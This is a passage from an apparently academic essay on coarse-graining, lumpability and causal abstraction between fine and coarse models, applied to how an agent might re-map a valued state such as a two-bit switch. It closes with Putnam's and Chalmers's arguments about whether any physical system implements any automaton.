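Lumpability rules out some partitions of the two-bit switch. Suppose that only action *a* changes the switch. Since *a* flips both bits, (1,1) and (0,0) alternate, and so do (1,0) and (0,1). If "on" means x = 1, *a* takes every "on" state to an "off" state and every "off" state to an "on" state, so the partition is lumpable. The same is true if "on" means y = 1. But if "on" means that both bits are 1, the "off" block contains (0,0), which *a* turns on, and (1,0), which *a* leaves off. That partition isn't lumpable, and neither is the one where "on" means that at least one bit is 1.

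The agent used to believe that *a* flips the switch, and only two of the four maps keep that law true everywhere, which is a reason to prefer those two. This can't be a reason to prefer one of them to the other, because *a* acts on both bits in the same way, so any argument from its effects that favoured x would favour y equally. The same symmetry also produces a lumpable partition with three blocks, in which (1,0) and (0,1) form a single state that is neither on nor off.

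### Robertson and Wallace on what to throw away

The philosopher Michael Redhead called coarse-graining "one of the most deceitful artifices" he had come across in theoretical physics. Robertson (2018), in *Asymmetry, Abstraction, and Autonomy*, quotes this remark and defends the practice. Critics argue that because the laws of mechanics work equally well forwards and backwards in time, an entropy increase that appears only in a coarse-grained description must be an illusion or reflect human limits.

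The complaint applies to the usual defence of coarse-graining, which goes back to an example from Gibbs. A drop of ink in a glass of water keeps its volume but stretches into ever finer threads until the water looks evenly blue. On this defence, physicists may treat the ink as evenly spread because their instruments can't detect the threads. Robertson replies that limited precision is neither sufficient nor necessary to justify a coarse-graining. Some partitions match what people can measure but have no laws of their own, and physicists who derive such laws don't consider how precise their instruments are.

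Robertson instead proposes choosing a coarse-graining because it reveals *autonomous* dynamics, meaning that the coarse description evolves independently of the discarded details. The centre of mass of everyone in Cambridge, for example, is well defined, but it is useless if the only way to predict it is to follow each person and take the average again. In the Game of Life, by contrast, simple rules turn the cells of a grid on and off, and some patterns, called gliders, travel across the grid at a quarter of a cell per step. We can often predict where a glider will be without working out what each cell does.

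For a gas, the method starts with a probability distribution over microstates and splits it into a relevant part, which the coarse description keeps, and an irrelevant part, which it drops. The relevant part's exact rate of change depends on its current value, its past values and the initial irrelevant part, so its law is not autonomous. The law becomes autonomous under two assumptions, that the influence of the past fades much faster than the relevant part changes, and that the initial irrelevant part has no lasting effect.

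In *Probability and Irreversibility in Modern Statistical Mechanics*, Wallace (2021) applies this reasoning to a dilute gas. The relevant part is the probability of finding a single molecule at a given position with a given momentum, and the irrelevant part is the correlations between molecules. The two assumptions then give the Boltzmann equation, which physicists use to predict how such gases change. Physicists can check the first assumption from the mechanics, at least to their usual standard of rigour. The second is about how the gas began, and Wallace thinks it very likely to hold if the initial correlations have a reasonably simple mathematical description.

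Robertson takes a test for such cases from Wallace's *The Logic of the Past Hypothesis* (2011). The test compares two procedures, coarse-graining after every small time step and following the exact laws to the end before coarse-graining once. A starting state is *forwards compatible* with a coarse-graining if both procedures give the same result. Lumpability is stricter because it requires them to agree for every starting state.

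This answers the charge of illusion fairly well, since a rise in entropy that appears on the second route can't be an artefact of repeated coarse-graining. Robertson answers the charge that the choice reflects human limits by saying that physicists aren't free to pick any coarse-graining they like, because few coarse-grainings give autonomous dynamics. But Robertson accepts that requiring autonomous dynamics won't help physicists find useful coarse-grainings, and that the successful ones have little in common. *Understanding probability and irreversibility in the Mori-Zwanzig projection operator formalism* (2021) also objects that philosophers study coarse-graining almost exclusively in connection with irreversibility and ignore its much wider use in physics.

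The spin-echo experiment shows how a coarse-graining can fail. Spins in a magnetic field rotate at slightly different rates, so they drift out of step and their combined signal dies away. A radio pulse then brings them back into step, and they give off an echo. Coarse-graining to the combined signal discards the correlations that produce the echo. Robertson replies that this state was never forwards compatible, so there was no reason to expect the coarse-graining to work.

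That answer is reasonable, but it brings Robertson closer to Jaynes than the dispute suggests. Without the pulse, the discarded correlations would have made no visible difference. Likewise, treating argon as one gas is adequate until someone installs a Whifnium piston, after which the amount of work depends on how much A1 is present. Whether a partition is autonomous is a fact about the world, but that fact can change when people gain a new way to act on the system. Robertson grants that a being small enough to handle single molecules might not regard the second law as an obvious regularity.

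### Starting from a question

Shalizi and Moore combine the two views into a procedure. They start with whatever you can observe and want to predict. If the past helps to predict the future even when you know the present observation, the partition is too coarse, so they split its blocks until the past no longer helps. They also merge blocks if the distinction between them makes no difference to the predictions. For example, how a piece of iron responds to a magnetic field depends on the fields it has been in before. Once you also record how magnetised the iron is now, you can forget its history.

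Shalizi and Moore show that, for a given starting set of observations, there is a unique coarsest partition that refines it and whose blocks form a Markov process. So once a physicist has chosen what to observe, the macrostates are fixed. But different observations generally lead to different macrostates, and Shalizi and Moore hold that no set of observations is privileged by nature.

The starting observations also keep the procedure from producing a trivial partition. A partition with one block obeys a perfect law, since the system is always in that block, but that law doesn't predict anything of interest.

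The procedure is hard to apply in an ontological crisis because it needs an observation for every microstate. In the switch example, the agent has observations only for (1,1) and (0,0). It could extend them by calling a state "on" only if both bits are 1 and then refining, but under *a* this would lead to the three-block partition, which leaves the value of the mixed states undecided. If it started with x = 1 or y = 1, it would already have a lumpable partition and no reason to change it. The agent could instead classify (1,0) by its sensor's reading, but the sensor might respond to something the agent never cared about.

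### How long, and how exactly?

Hardly any macrostates outside textbook examples are perfectly autonomous. Robertson (2021), in *Autonomy generalised; or, Why doesn't physics matter more?*, argues that autonomy comes in degrees, and the degree someone needs depends partly on how far ahead they want to predict.

Suppose a fly is in a house with two rooms joined by a door. Each room has a near half, beside the door, and a far half. Each second, a fly in a far half is equally likely to stay there or move to the near half of the same room. A fly in a near half moves to the far half with probability 0.5, stays where it is with probability 0.49, and goes through the door to the near half of the other room with probability 0.01.

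Grouping the four places by room is not exactly lumpable, because the chance of changing rooms in the next second is 0.01 from a near half and 0 from a far half. Predicting without any error therefore requires tracking all four places. But knowing which half the fly is in never changes the probability that it will be in a given room later by more than one percentage point, so the two rooms make good macrostates for most purposes. For predictions 500 seconds or more ahead, a single block works nearly as well as the two rooms, because by then the fly is almost equally likely to be in either room wherever it started.

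Real materials behave in the same way. Shalizi and Moore give the example of a litre of gas whose pressure and energy someone measures once a year. The molecules mix so thoroughly between measurements that one year's reading doesn't help predict the next.

They also compare two descriptions of a cubic centimetre of argon by the fraction of information in the present state that helps predict the next one. When the internal energy is measured every millisecond, each value contains about 33.3 bits, of which 28.9, or 87 per cent, help predict the next value. For the complete microstate, the fraction is about half even with steps of a nanosecond, and it would be close to zero with steps of a millisecond. The best level of description for one time interval can therefore be almost useless for another.

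Spin glasses, which are disordered magnets in which the forces on each spin conflict, are an extreme case. The material can settle into many arrangements, separated by energy barriers of all heights. It can cross a low barrier quickly, but a high one might take longer than a human lifetime. An experimenter can safely treat the high barriers as impassable and use only the arrangements that the material can reach during the experiment. Someone who intended to watch for a million years would need more macrostates.

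There is also an upper limit. Henri Poincaré proved that an isolated gas in a box will eventually return very close to its initial state, though for any ordinary amount of gas this would take an extremely long time. Wallace and Robertson both say their derivations hold only for times much shorter than that.

The choice of time scale can change what an agent does. Suppose the fly's owner has a robot whose goal is to keep the fly in the kitchen, and the robot learns about the near and far halves. If it plans one second ahead and cares about differences of one percentage point, it has reason to chase the fly away from the door. If it plans ten minutes ahead and can act only once, there is almost no point in chasing the fly or checking which room the fly is in.

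## Does getting interventions right leave only one map?

The robot that guards the fly needs to know where the fly will go if left alone and where it will go if the robot shuts the door. Macrostates that predict a system well while nobody touches it can still mislead an agent that acts on it. The agent could therefore require φ's coarse states to predict the effects of interventions correctly too. This rules out some maps that fit everything the agent has observed.

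### Two routes to the same prediction

Doctors once treated total cholesterol as a cause of heart disease, but trials of diets that raised or lowered it gave contradictory results about whether more cholesterol was harmful. In *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models*, Rubenstein, Weichwald and colleagues (2017) explain the conflict by splitting the total into two kinds of cholesterol. On the account they follow, LDL raises the risk of heart disease and HDL lowers it, so two diets can have the same effect on the total and opposite effects on the heart. Many cardiologists now doubt that HDL itself is protective, but the problem arises whenever the two kinds have different effects. "Raise total cholesterol by ten units" is ambiguous until someone specifies which kind to raise.

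Total cholesterol is a coarse-graining of the pair (LDL, HDL), and Rubenstein and colleagues give a condition that it fails. They take a fine causal model, a coarse one, and a list of permitted interventions for each. Two maps connect the models: φ sends fine states to coarse states, as before, and ω sends fine interventions to coarse interventions. The coarse model is an *exact transformation* of the fine one if, for every permitted fine intervention i,

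φ(P_fine after i) = P_coarse after ω(i)

where each P is a probability distribution over the states of that model. To get the left-hand side, you perform i in the fine model, work out how likely each fine state is afterwards, and add up the probabilities within each block of φ. To get the right-hand side, you translate the intervention first and do all the work in the coarse model. Both routes have to end at the same probabilities.

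ω must also meet two conditions. Every coarse intervention must be the translation of at least one fine intervention, so that nobody reasons about actions that can't be carried out. ω must also preserve order, which means that if one fine intervention does everything another does and more, its translation must include everything the other's translation does. Suppose the coarse model records only the sum of two dials, and the first dial reads 1. Setting the second dial to 0 makes the sum 1, and setting the first dial to 0 as well makes the sum 0. In the fine model the second step adds to the first, but in the coarse model it would replace setting the sum to 1 with setting it to 0, so Rubenstein and colleagues exclude this translation.

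Averages can meet the definition. Take a linear model with n inputs W and m outputs Z, in which output i is

Zᵢ = Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ Wⱼ + noise

and suppose that every column of the matrix A adds up to the same number a, so that each input has the same total effect on the outputs. Adding up the outputs and dividing by m gives

average Z = (an/m) × average W + average noise

which is a causal model with just two variables. (Rubenstein and colleagues print the coefficient as a/m, which leaves out the step from the sum of the inputs to their average.)

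For example, suppose two pumps fill three tanks. For each notch on its dial, the first pump sends 6 litres to the first tank, and the second sends 2 litres to each tank. Then a = 6, n = 2 and m = 3, so the coefficient is 4. If the average setting is one notch, the tanks receive 4 litres on average, whether both pumps are at 1 or one is at 2 and the other is off. If the second pump sent only 1 litre to each tank, the same average setting could deliver an average of 4 litres or 2, depending on which pump was running, which is the same problem as in the cholesterol example. Even when the pumps deliver equal totals per notch, the theorem covers only interventions that set all the pumps, all the tanks, or both. Setting just one pump doesn't fix the average setting, so it doesn't translate into an intervention on the averages.

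*Abstracting Causal Models* (Beckers and Halpern, 2018) gives an example with 99 voters and a campaign that can air either, both or neither of two advertisements. The fine model has a variable for each vote. The coarse model divides the voters into three groups of 33, such as older wealthy people, "soccer moms" and young singles, and records only how many in each group vote yes and which side wins. If the campaign can intervene only on the advertisements, the coarse model is an exact transformation. Beckers and Halpern stress that interventions on a single voter are not allowed, because it is unclear which coarse intervention would correspond to making voter 3 vote yes.

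### Unrelated models that pass

How strict the definition is depends on the list of permitted interventions. At one extreme, the list contains only the *empty intervention*, which means leaving the system alone. The coarse model then has to match only the observed frequencies.

*Neural Causal Abstractions* (Xia and Bareinboim, 2024) describes an invented cancer drug that patients take in two doses. The drug helps only people from wealthy backgrounds, who are also more likely to take both doses. Of the patients who take both, 85 per cent recover, but only half would recover if doctors made everyone take both. A coarse model with the variables "fully treated" and "recovered" can reproduce every observed frequency and still wrongly predict 85 per cent recovery under compulsory treatment.

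Beckers and Halpern go further and construct pairs of unrelated models that are exact transformations of each other. Suppose a model of a stopped clock assigns probability 1 to the hands being at ten past four, and a model of a parked car assigns probability 1 to the engine being off. Let φ map every state of the clock to "engine off". If the only permitted intervention is the empty one, the car model is an exact transformation of the clock model. A similar map in the other direction makes the clock model an exact transformation of the car model.

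Another of their examples compares two models of a pair of lamps. In the first model, lamp 2 copies lamp 1, and the only permitted interventions set lamp 1. In the second, the lamps are independent, and the only permitted interventions set both lamps to the same state. If φ leaves every state unchanged and ω translates "turn on lamp 1" as "turn on both lamps", each model is an exact transformation of the other, because both lamps always end up in the same state. The bits of the two-bit switch had likewise always moved together, and an agent that could only press *a* could not learn whether one bit was driving the other.

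A coarse model can even contain more detail than the fine one. For example, the fine model could describe a house, and the coarse model could add a variable for whether the house is haunted. The coarse model works like the original if the house isn't haunted, but anything can happen if it is. Beckers and Halpern point out that a map φ from each original state to the same state plus "not haunted" passes too.

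Chance can also hide a difference between two models. Xia and Bareinboim describe an alarm that rings if there is an earthquake or smoke, but noise reverses its response half the time. Earthquakes and smoke each have a probability of one half. A coarse model replaces them with a single variable, "disaster", which is true if either occurs. In one version of this model, the alarm responds to disasters, subject to the noise. In another, it ignores disasters and rings at random. Both versions are exact transformations under a broad set of interventions, because the real alarm rings half the time whatever anyone does.

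If only the empty intervention is permitted, φ itself is barely constrained. All eight combinations of earthquake, smoke and alarm are equally likely, so Xia and Bareinboim can rearrange them among the coarse states without changing any probability. One of their rearranged maps uses the smoke as the coarse alarm. The coarse model has two states with probability 3/8 and two with probability 1/8, so a map reproduces these probabilities if it sends three fine states to each of the first two and one to each of the others. 1,120 maps do this.

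### Stricter definitions

Beckers and Halpern respond with a series of stronger requirements. For a *uniform transformation*, the match must hold whatever the probabilities of the fine model's background conditions. They prove that this happens exactly when each background condition of the fine model has a counterpart in the coarse one and the two routes give the same state in every case.

This excludes the alarm that rings at random. When the noise doesn't reverse the real alarm, the real alarm rings if there is a disaster and is silent if there isn't, but the coarse alarm would do the same thing in both cases.

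Beckers and Halpern appear to be mistaken when they say that it also excludes pairs like the clock and the car. φ maps all of the clock's states to "engine off", so whatever their probabilities, the car model can put all its probability there. The two lamp models and the haunted house also pass, as Beckers and Halpern say.

All three fail the next requirement, *τ-abstraction* (τ is Beckers and Halpern's letter for φ). It requires φ to map at least one fine state to each coarse state. The house and the clock fail this because no fine state of the house corresponds to "haunted", and no state of the clock corresponds to "engine on". It also requires φ to determine ω. To translate an intervention, you apply φ to every fine state compatible with it. If the results are exactly the coarse states compatible with some coarse intervention, that intervention is the translation. Otherwise, there is no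 translation. The lamps fail this because φ changes nothing, so "turn on lamp 1" must stay "turn on lamp 1".

This still doesn't help much if only the empty intervention is permitted. Any map from the eight alarm states that reaches all four coarse states then gives a τ-abstraction, because the coarse model can treat its variables as independent and let the background conditions account for the rest. There are 40,824 of these maps, more than before, because the coarse model's probabilities are no longer fixed.

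*Strong abstraction* requires every coarse intervention to have a fine counterpart and permits every fine intervention that has a coarse translation, so one can no longer choose a short list of permitted interventions. *Constructive abstraction* also requires each coarse variable to have a separate group of fine variables, though some fine variables may be left out. The averaging theorem gives a constructive abstraction. The separate-groups requirement excludes none of Beckers and Halpern's remaining examples, and they conjecture that strong abstractions are already constructive, subject to some technical conditions.

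Xia and Bareinboim require such a map to meet the *abstract invariance condition*, under which two fine settings may share a coarse value only if they have the same coarse-level effects on whatever comes next. This condition plays roughly the same role for interventions as lumpability does for a system left alone.

In the alarm example, this condition rules out all but one of the seven ways to sort the four combinations of earthquake and smoke into two blocks. The alarm responds the same way to an earthquake, smoke, or both, so these must form one block, and "neither" forms the other. Anyone who can cause earthquakes and smoke can therefore find the right coarse variable without having thought of the word "disaster".

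### Changing the mass

Strong abstraction excludes some sensible descriptions. In one of Beckers and Halpern's examples, the fine model gives an object's mass m, velocity v and height h, and the coarse model gives its kinetic energy, ½mv², and its potential energy, 9.81mh.

Suppose someone sets an object's mass to 2 kilograms without changing its velocity or height. An object of that mass could have any kinetic and potential energy, depending on its velocity and height, so under the rule for translating interventions, setting the mass counts as no intervention in the coarse model. But if the object had a mass of 1 kilogram, a velocity of 1 metre per second and a height of 1 metre, its kinetic energy doubles from 0.5 joules and its potential energy doubles from 9.81 joules. The coarse model therefore can't predict the change.

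The description becomes a τ-abstraction again if every permitted intervention sets mass, velocity and height together. So the two energies are good coarse variables for someone who throws balls of known mass, but poor ones for someone who loads a moving lorry. Jaynes made a similar point about argon, where a new way of separating the gas made the old macrostates inadequate.

In another excluded example, the fine model is a grid of 100 by 100 black or white pixels, and the coarse model counts the black pixels in the top half and in the left half. These halves share a quarter of the grid, so setting the top count to 5,000 forces the left count to be at least 2,500. Both counts are still well defined, and someone might care about both.

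Researchers have not agreed on which of these limits an abstraction should satisfy. Zennaro (2022), in *Abstraction between Structural Causal Models*, compares the definitions and finds that they differ over whether a coarse model may leave out some of the fine variables and whether it may contain variables that correspond to no fine variable. Rubenstein and colleagues let one fine variable contribute to several coarse ones, as the shared pixels do. An agent that wanted to use a causal test to choose φ would first have to choose among these definitions.

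### The switch under both actions

The two-bit switch is small enough to check completely. Action *a* flips both bits and *b* flips only x. A coarse variable passes if its present value and the action always determine its next value.

| Coarse variable | Effect of *a* | Effect of *b* | Tells (1,1) from (0,0)? |
|---|---|---|---|
| x = 1 | always flips it | always flips it | yes |
| y = 1 | always flips it | never changes it | yes |
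| Both bits are 1 | from "off", depends on the bits | from "off", depends on the bits | yes |
| At least one bit is 1 | from "on", depends on the bits | from "on", depends on the bits | yes |
| The bits are equal | never changes it | always flips it | no |

"Both" and "at least one" already failed under *a* alone, so they still fail when *b* is added. "x = 1" and "y = 1" pass with both actions. "The bits are equal" also passes and has valid laws of its own, but it puts (1,1) and (0,0) in the same block, so it can't be the old switch.

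The failures appear only because the test includes microstates that have never occurred. If the switch always starts at (1,1) or (0,0) and the agent can only press *a*, all four original maps give exact transformations. A uniform transformation requires the match to hold for any starting state, and two of the maps fail that requirement.

Under *a* alone, the agent could also treat (1,0) and (0,1) as a third state, neither on nor off. Action *b* rules this out because it leads from (1,0) to (0,0), which is off, and from (0,1) to (1,1), which is on, so no single law covers what *b* does to the third state. Of the 15 partitions of the four microstates, only five pass with both actions: the three in the table, the one that keeps every microstate separate, and the one that lumps them all together.

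Setting a bit is a stricter test of a map than flipping it. Suppose the agent can force x to be 1. This changes whether the bits are equal only if x was 0, so "the bits are equal" now has the same problem as the two energies. The rule for translating interventions treats setting x as having no effect on whether the bits are equal, but sometimes it does have one. "x = 1" and "y = 1" still pass, because setting one bit doesn't affect the other.

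The agent is left with two maps that still disagree about whether *b* destroys the valued state. Unlike *a*, *b* affects the two bits differently. But each bit follows a simple, exact law under *b*, and the old model had no law about *b* to compare these laws with.

A richer old model might have settled the matter. Suppose the agent also believed that a lamp is lit exactly when the switch is on, and it turns out that the lamp is wired to x alone. Then "y = 1" fails, because the lamp can be lit or dark while y is 1, and "x = 1" is the only map that keeps both old laws. (This assumes that the agent has no doubts about what counts as a lit lamp.)

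But suppose the lamp is lit only when both bits are 1. If "on" means x = 1, *a* always flips the switch, but the lamp is sometimes dark while the switch is on. If "on" means that both bits are 1, the lamp is lit exactly when the switch is on, but *a* sometimes fails to flip it. No map keeps both laws. The old model was wrong about states the agent had never encountered, and the agent has to decide which of its beliefs about the switch mattered more.

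Rubenstein and colleagues acknowledge that they offer no criterion for choosing among the exact transformations of a model. They also prove that leaving a model unchanged is an exact transformation, and that applying two exact transformations in sequence is another. So even in the best case, the fine model itself passes a test of this kind, and so does every intermediate model reached by exact transformations on the way to a coarser one.

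### Which variables belong together?

So far φ has sorted the values of a few given variables. An agent with a much more detailed model also has to decide which variables to group, as the campaign did with its voters.

The groups in Beckers and Halpern's example look natural because the members of each group respond to the advertisements with the same probabilities, but the transformation can be exact without this property. Someone could divide the voters alphabetically, count the yes votes in each third of the list, and let the coarse model's background conditions record how each third would respond to each combination of advertisements. The three counts would still add up to the total, which determines who wins. Every division into three groups of 33 gives an exact transformation, and there are about 2 × 10⁴⁴ of them. Adding interventions that fix all the votes in a group doesn't rule out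 any of these divisions, since such interventions work equally well for all of them.

The causal test would therefore not help a campaign manager who had promised to win over "the second group" to find out who was in it.

The test is more informative if some things in the coarse model have no effect on others. Suppose that in the old model, the first advertisement affects only the first group, the second affects only the second group, and neither affects the third. Suppose also that exactly 33 voters respond to the first advertisement alone, another 33 to the second alone, and the rest to neither. Then only one division fits, because if the second group included even one voter who responds to the first advertisement, that advertisement would affect the second group, which the old model rules out. But if only 20 voters responded to the first advertisement, the manager could fill the other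 13 places in the first group with any of the voters who respond to neither.

The same kind of information would identify the right bit of the switch. If the agent's old model had included *b* and *b* had no effect on the switch in that model, "on" would have to mean y = 1. If *b* had flipped the switch in that model, "on" would have to mean x = 1.

Once someone has fixed the groups and their values, they may be able to learn how the coarse variables affect one another without experimenting on the system. Xia and Bareinboim prove that data about the fine variables determine the answer to a coarse causal question exactly when the translated data and a causal diagram of the groups would determine it. This is useful to an economist who has already decided to combine consumption, investment and trade into GDP, but an agent in an ontological crisis still has to make that kind of decision.

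### Maps that lose something

The causal test may also be too strict for ordinary use. Few everyday categories have members with exactly the same effects, yet people still manage to act on them. *Causal Abstraction Inference under Lossy Representations* (Xia and Bareinboim, 2025) extends the theory to maps that violate the abstract invariance condition.

In their example, two insurance companies sell three plans. Plans 1 and 2 are cheap and plan 3 is expensive. The chance that the insurer approves a claim is 0.9 under plans 1 and 3 but 0.1 under plan 2. An analyst who records only whether a plan is cheap treats plans 1 and 2 as the same, so "buy a cheap plan" has no single effect on the chance of approval.

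Xia and Bareinboim treat the coarse intervention as a random choice between the fine ones, weighted by how often each would normally occur. At the first company, 80 per cent of customers with cheap plans have plan 1, so the chance of approval is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74. At the second company the proportions are reversed, and the chance is 0.26. In the fine model the company affects approval only through the plan it sells, but the coarse model doesn't distinguish between the cheap plans, so it needs a new arrow from the company to the approval of the claim.

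This kind of average is easier to defend than the one de Blanc's procedure gave for the middle cell of the corridor, because a customer who asks for a cheap plan may get either one and can find out later which. But someone still has to choose the weights, and Xia and Bareinboim point out that the fine model doesn't determine them uniquely. For a customer whose broker always picks plan 1, the right answer is 0.9 at both companies.

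If lossy maps are allowed, the rejected definitions of "on" become admissible again. Suppose "on" means that both bits are 1, so that "off" covers (0,0), (1,0) and (0,1). If the agent weights these three states by how often they have occurred, (0,0) gets all the weight, and in the coarse model *a* always turns the switch on. If it weights them equally, *a* turns the switch on a third of the time. The first set of weights reproduces the agent's old model perfectly until somebody presses *b*.

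### Scoring explanations on simulated systems

Nobody can check every state of a larger system by hand, so researchers use scores for how well a coarse model fits a fine one. In *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems*, Méloux, Pimentel and colleagues (2026) tested over thirty of these scores. They built ten simulated systems, each with a high-level explanation that experts accept, then broke either the explanation or the system. A reliable score should be worse for the broken versions.

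Some of the scores measured how well the coarse model reproduced observed behaviour, and others measured sensitivity to inputs or shared information. None of these reliably separated the sound explanations from the broken ones. Scores based on interventions did, but only if they also tested the variables that the explanation left out. Leaving out a variable implies that it makes no difference, and changing the variable tests whether that is true.

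Méloux and colleagues compute their own score, the *causal abstraction error*, by sampling. They pick a coarse intervention at random, then one of the fine interventions that would carry it out, and then a background condition. They run both models and measure how far apart the results are. Repeating this gives an average error. The score passed every test on all ten systems, and in some cases it stabilized after 30 sampled interventions. This is good evidence that the causal approach detects bad maps in practice, at least in systems where researchers can intervene freely and already know a sound explanation.

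Their benchmark compares sound explanations with broken ones, so it doesn't test whether a score can distinguish between two sound ones. Applying a version of the score to the switch shows why that would be difficult. Suppose that *a* always flips the switch in the coarse model, and that the test samples "on" and "off" equally often, then picks a matching microstate at random. If "on" means that both bits are 1, or that at least one is, the prediction is wrong a third of the time. If the test samples only the two familiar microstates, it finds no errors under any of the four maps. The maps "x = 1" and "y = 1" have zero error under both sampling methods, and changing the bit that each one leaves out doesn't affect the bit it keeps.

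## Can any physical system be mapped onto any abstract model?

Requiring φ to get interventions right cut the agent's four maps of the switch to two. With no requirements, the agent could map almost anything onto almost anything else. Philosophers have studied this freedom mainly for computers and minds, where they ask what it takes for a physical system to *implement* an abstract model such as a program. A *triviality argument* is an argument that almost any system implements almost any model if there are no limits on the map.

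### A program in a rock

Putnam gave the best-known triviality argument in an appendix to *Representation and Reality* (1988). It is about *finite-state automata*, abstract machines with a limited number of states and a rule for moving between them. Suppose an automaton has two states, A and B, and each always leads to the other. If it starts in A, its first three states are A, B, A. Putnam's own example lasts seven minutes, but three are enough to find this run in a rock:

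1. The rock is an *open system*, which means that light, gravity and other influences keep reaching it from outside. Putnam argues that some of these come from natural clocks, so the rock is never in exactly the same microstate twice.
2. Let r₁ be the set of microstates the rock passes through in the first minute, r₂ the set for the second minute and r₃ the set for the third. These sets don't overlap, because no microstate recurs.
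3. The automaton is in A at the first and third steps, so join r₁ and r₃ into one physical state, a, which means "r₁ or r₃". Let b be r₂.
4. Map a to A and b to B. The rock goes through a, b, a, which matches A, B, A.

This relies only on the rock never repeating itself. The same three minutes also match an automaton that moves from A to B and then stays in B, if b means "r₂ or r₃".

If implementing the right automaton is enough to have a mind, then the rock has a mind. Putnam, who had once proposed that pain is a functional state, took this as a reason to reject functionalism.

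Searle, in *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?* (1990), makes a similar claim about the wall behind him. He says the wall is running Wordstar, an early word processor, because it contains so many moving molecules that some pattern in their movement has the same structure as the program. He doesn't show how to find the pattern. Shagrir, in *Computation, implementation, cognition*, mentions an earlier version from the 1970s, in which Ian Hinckfuss said that a bucket of water in the sun implements the functional organisation of a person.

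Searle's main objection is that a physical state is computational only relative to someone's interpretation. A carburettor can't be made out of pigeons because it has to have certain physical effects, whereas a computer only needs something that people can treat as 0s and 1s. Searle grants that a tighter definition of computation could probably rule out the claim that a wall is running Wordstar, but he thinks his objection would still hold.

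### Newman on bare structure

*Mr. Russell's "Causal Theory of Perception"* (Newman, 1928) makes an older argument of this kind about physics. Bertrand Russell had proposed that if nobody perceives a part of the world, we can know only its structure. Newman replied that this would be almost no knowledge.

Two systems have the same structure if you can pair off their members so that related members of one always match related members of the other. For example, suppose you draw a dot for each person in a group and join two dots with a line whenever the people they represent know each other. The dots and the people then have the same structure, even though being joined by a line is a very different relation from knowing each other.

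Suppose each of four people knows exactly two of the others, so that their acquaintanceships form a ring. If someone says that four pebbles also have this structure under some relation, you learn only that there are four pebbles, because anyone can imagine four pebbles in a ring and call neighbours "related". Newman concludes that if we know only that *some* relation gives the unperceived world its structure, we can discover by observation only how many things it contains.

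Newman can answer the objection that an arbitrary list of pairs isn't a real relation, because once the things have names, he can easily produce relations that are real but trivial. If four events are named a, α, β and γ, then "has a name from a different alphabet" relates the first to each of the others. The defender would then have to separate important relations from trivial ones, and Newman thinks it absurd to treat importance as a basic feature of the world. His solution is to accept that we know the relation itself, such as closeness in space and time, as well as the structure it produces.

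This doesn't help against Putnam, whose argument already uses a definite relation between the rock's states, their order in time. He can still choose how to group those states.

### What would have happened otherwise

In *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, Chalmers (1996) objects that Putnam matched the rock to only a single run of the automaton. To implement the automaton, the rock would also have to make the right transitions if it were in states that did not occur in that run.

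One gap is that being in state a doesn't guarantee that b comes next. If a lorry had driven past at 12:01, the rock might have entered a microstate outside r₂. Putnam argues that the rock's state in one minute, together with the influences that reach the rock, determines its state in the next. But he includes influences that arrive during that next minute, and Chalmers thinks this assumes too much.

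The other gap is that an automaton can have states that a particular run never visits. Suppose ours also has states C and D, which alternate if it starts in C. Putnam's map assigns none of the rock's microstates to C or D. If he picked some at random, we would have no reason to expect the rock to alternate between C and D.

Chalmers therefore requires that, for every transition in the automaton's rule, the system would make the matching transition however it got into the starting state. Putnam had objected that claims about what would have happened depend on a vague notion of which possible situations are most similar to the actual one. Chalmers replies that his condition doesn't depend on similarity, because it has to hold in all or nearly all situations, as a law of nature does.

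### A clock and a dial

Chalmers then shows that a small change to Putnam's argument meets this demand. The system needs a *clock*, a part that reliably passes through a series of different states, and a *dial*, a part that stays in whatever state someone puts it in. For the automaton with four states, the labels could be:

| Clock | Dial at 1 | Dial at 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | C |
| 2 | B | D |
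| 3 | A | C |
| 4 | B | D |

With the dial at 1, the system alternates between A and B. If the dial had been at 2, it would have alternated between C and D. Every box in the table leads to the right transition, except those in the last row. Chalmers handles that row by assuming that the clock never runs out of states. The same method works for any finite-state automaton without input.

Clocks and dials are easy to find. Radioactive decay might provide the clock, and marks on a rock can serve as the dial. Sprevak's *Three Challenges to Chalmers on Computational Implementation* (2012) suggests simply adding a wristwatch. It also notes that in the 1990s philosophers widely believed that counterfactuals, meaning facts about what would have happened in other circumstances, were enough to defeat the triviality arguments. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* (2025) notes that anyone who can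 freely join dissimilar physical states with "or" can reproduce counterfactuals too.

Chalmers concludes that automata without input are too simple to describe a mind, since each can only follow a fixed path into a cycle. Input makes the mapping harder, because a clock runs the same way whatever input it receives. But if a system records every input it has received, each history of inputs has its own physical state, which Chalmers can label with whatever state the automaton would have reached after that history.

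Suppose one machine outputs 0 for every number it is given, and another works out whether the number is prime and then outputs 0 either way. If the first machine has a dial and a record of its inputs, it also implements the second, although it never does any arithmetic. Chalmers finds this consequence counterintuitive but says we seem to have to accept it, at least for automata of this kind.

### Automata with separate parts

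Chalmers's solution uses *combinatorial-state automata*, whose states are lists of values, one for each part of the automaton. In a physical implementation, each part must have its own region of space, and every combination of values must lead to the next combination that the automaton specifies.

A small example shows how much stricter this is. An automaton could have two parts, each holding 0 or 1, which swap values every minute. To map a rock onto it, we put a clock in each half of the rock and label the left clock's successive states 1, 0, 1, 0 and the right clock's 0, 1, 0, 1. If the clocks start together, the labels swap every minute, as the automaton's values do. But if the right clock had been one step ahead, both labels would have started at 1. The automaton would have kept both values at 1, but a minute later both labels would have been 0. The map fails because neither clock responds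 to the other.

To get around this, each part could keep a record of the previous states of all the parts. Chalmers calculates that with three parts, the records triple in length at every step, so after 100 steps they are about 5 × 10⁴⁷ times as long. Any such system would soon be larger than the known universe. Chalmers doesn't think even a system that large should count as an implementation. He suggests requiring a uniform mechanism behind each transition, but leaves the details open.

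This is a good answer to the claim that a rock has a mind. It depends on the rule that each part has its own region, because without that rule a combinatorial-state automaton is no harder to implement than an ordinary one. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) revisits the problem for neural networks. Under minimal conditions, every neural network implements every algorithm if the map is unconstrained.

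### Do unused branches matter?

In *Counterfactuals cannot count*, Bishop (2002) argues that unused transitions can't matter to consciousness, even if they matter to implementation. Once we know a program's input, its branches reduce to a single path. Bishop uses Alan Turing's example of a wheel that clicks through three positions unless someone applies a brake. If the brake stays off, the wheel repeats the same cycle, and Putnam's method can match that cycle to the readings on a car's milometer.

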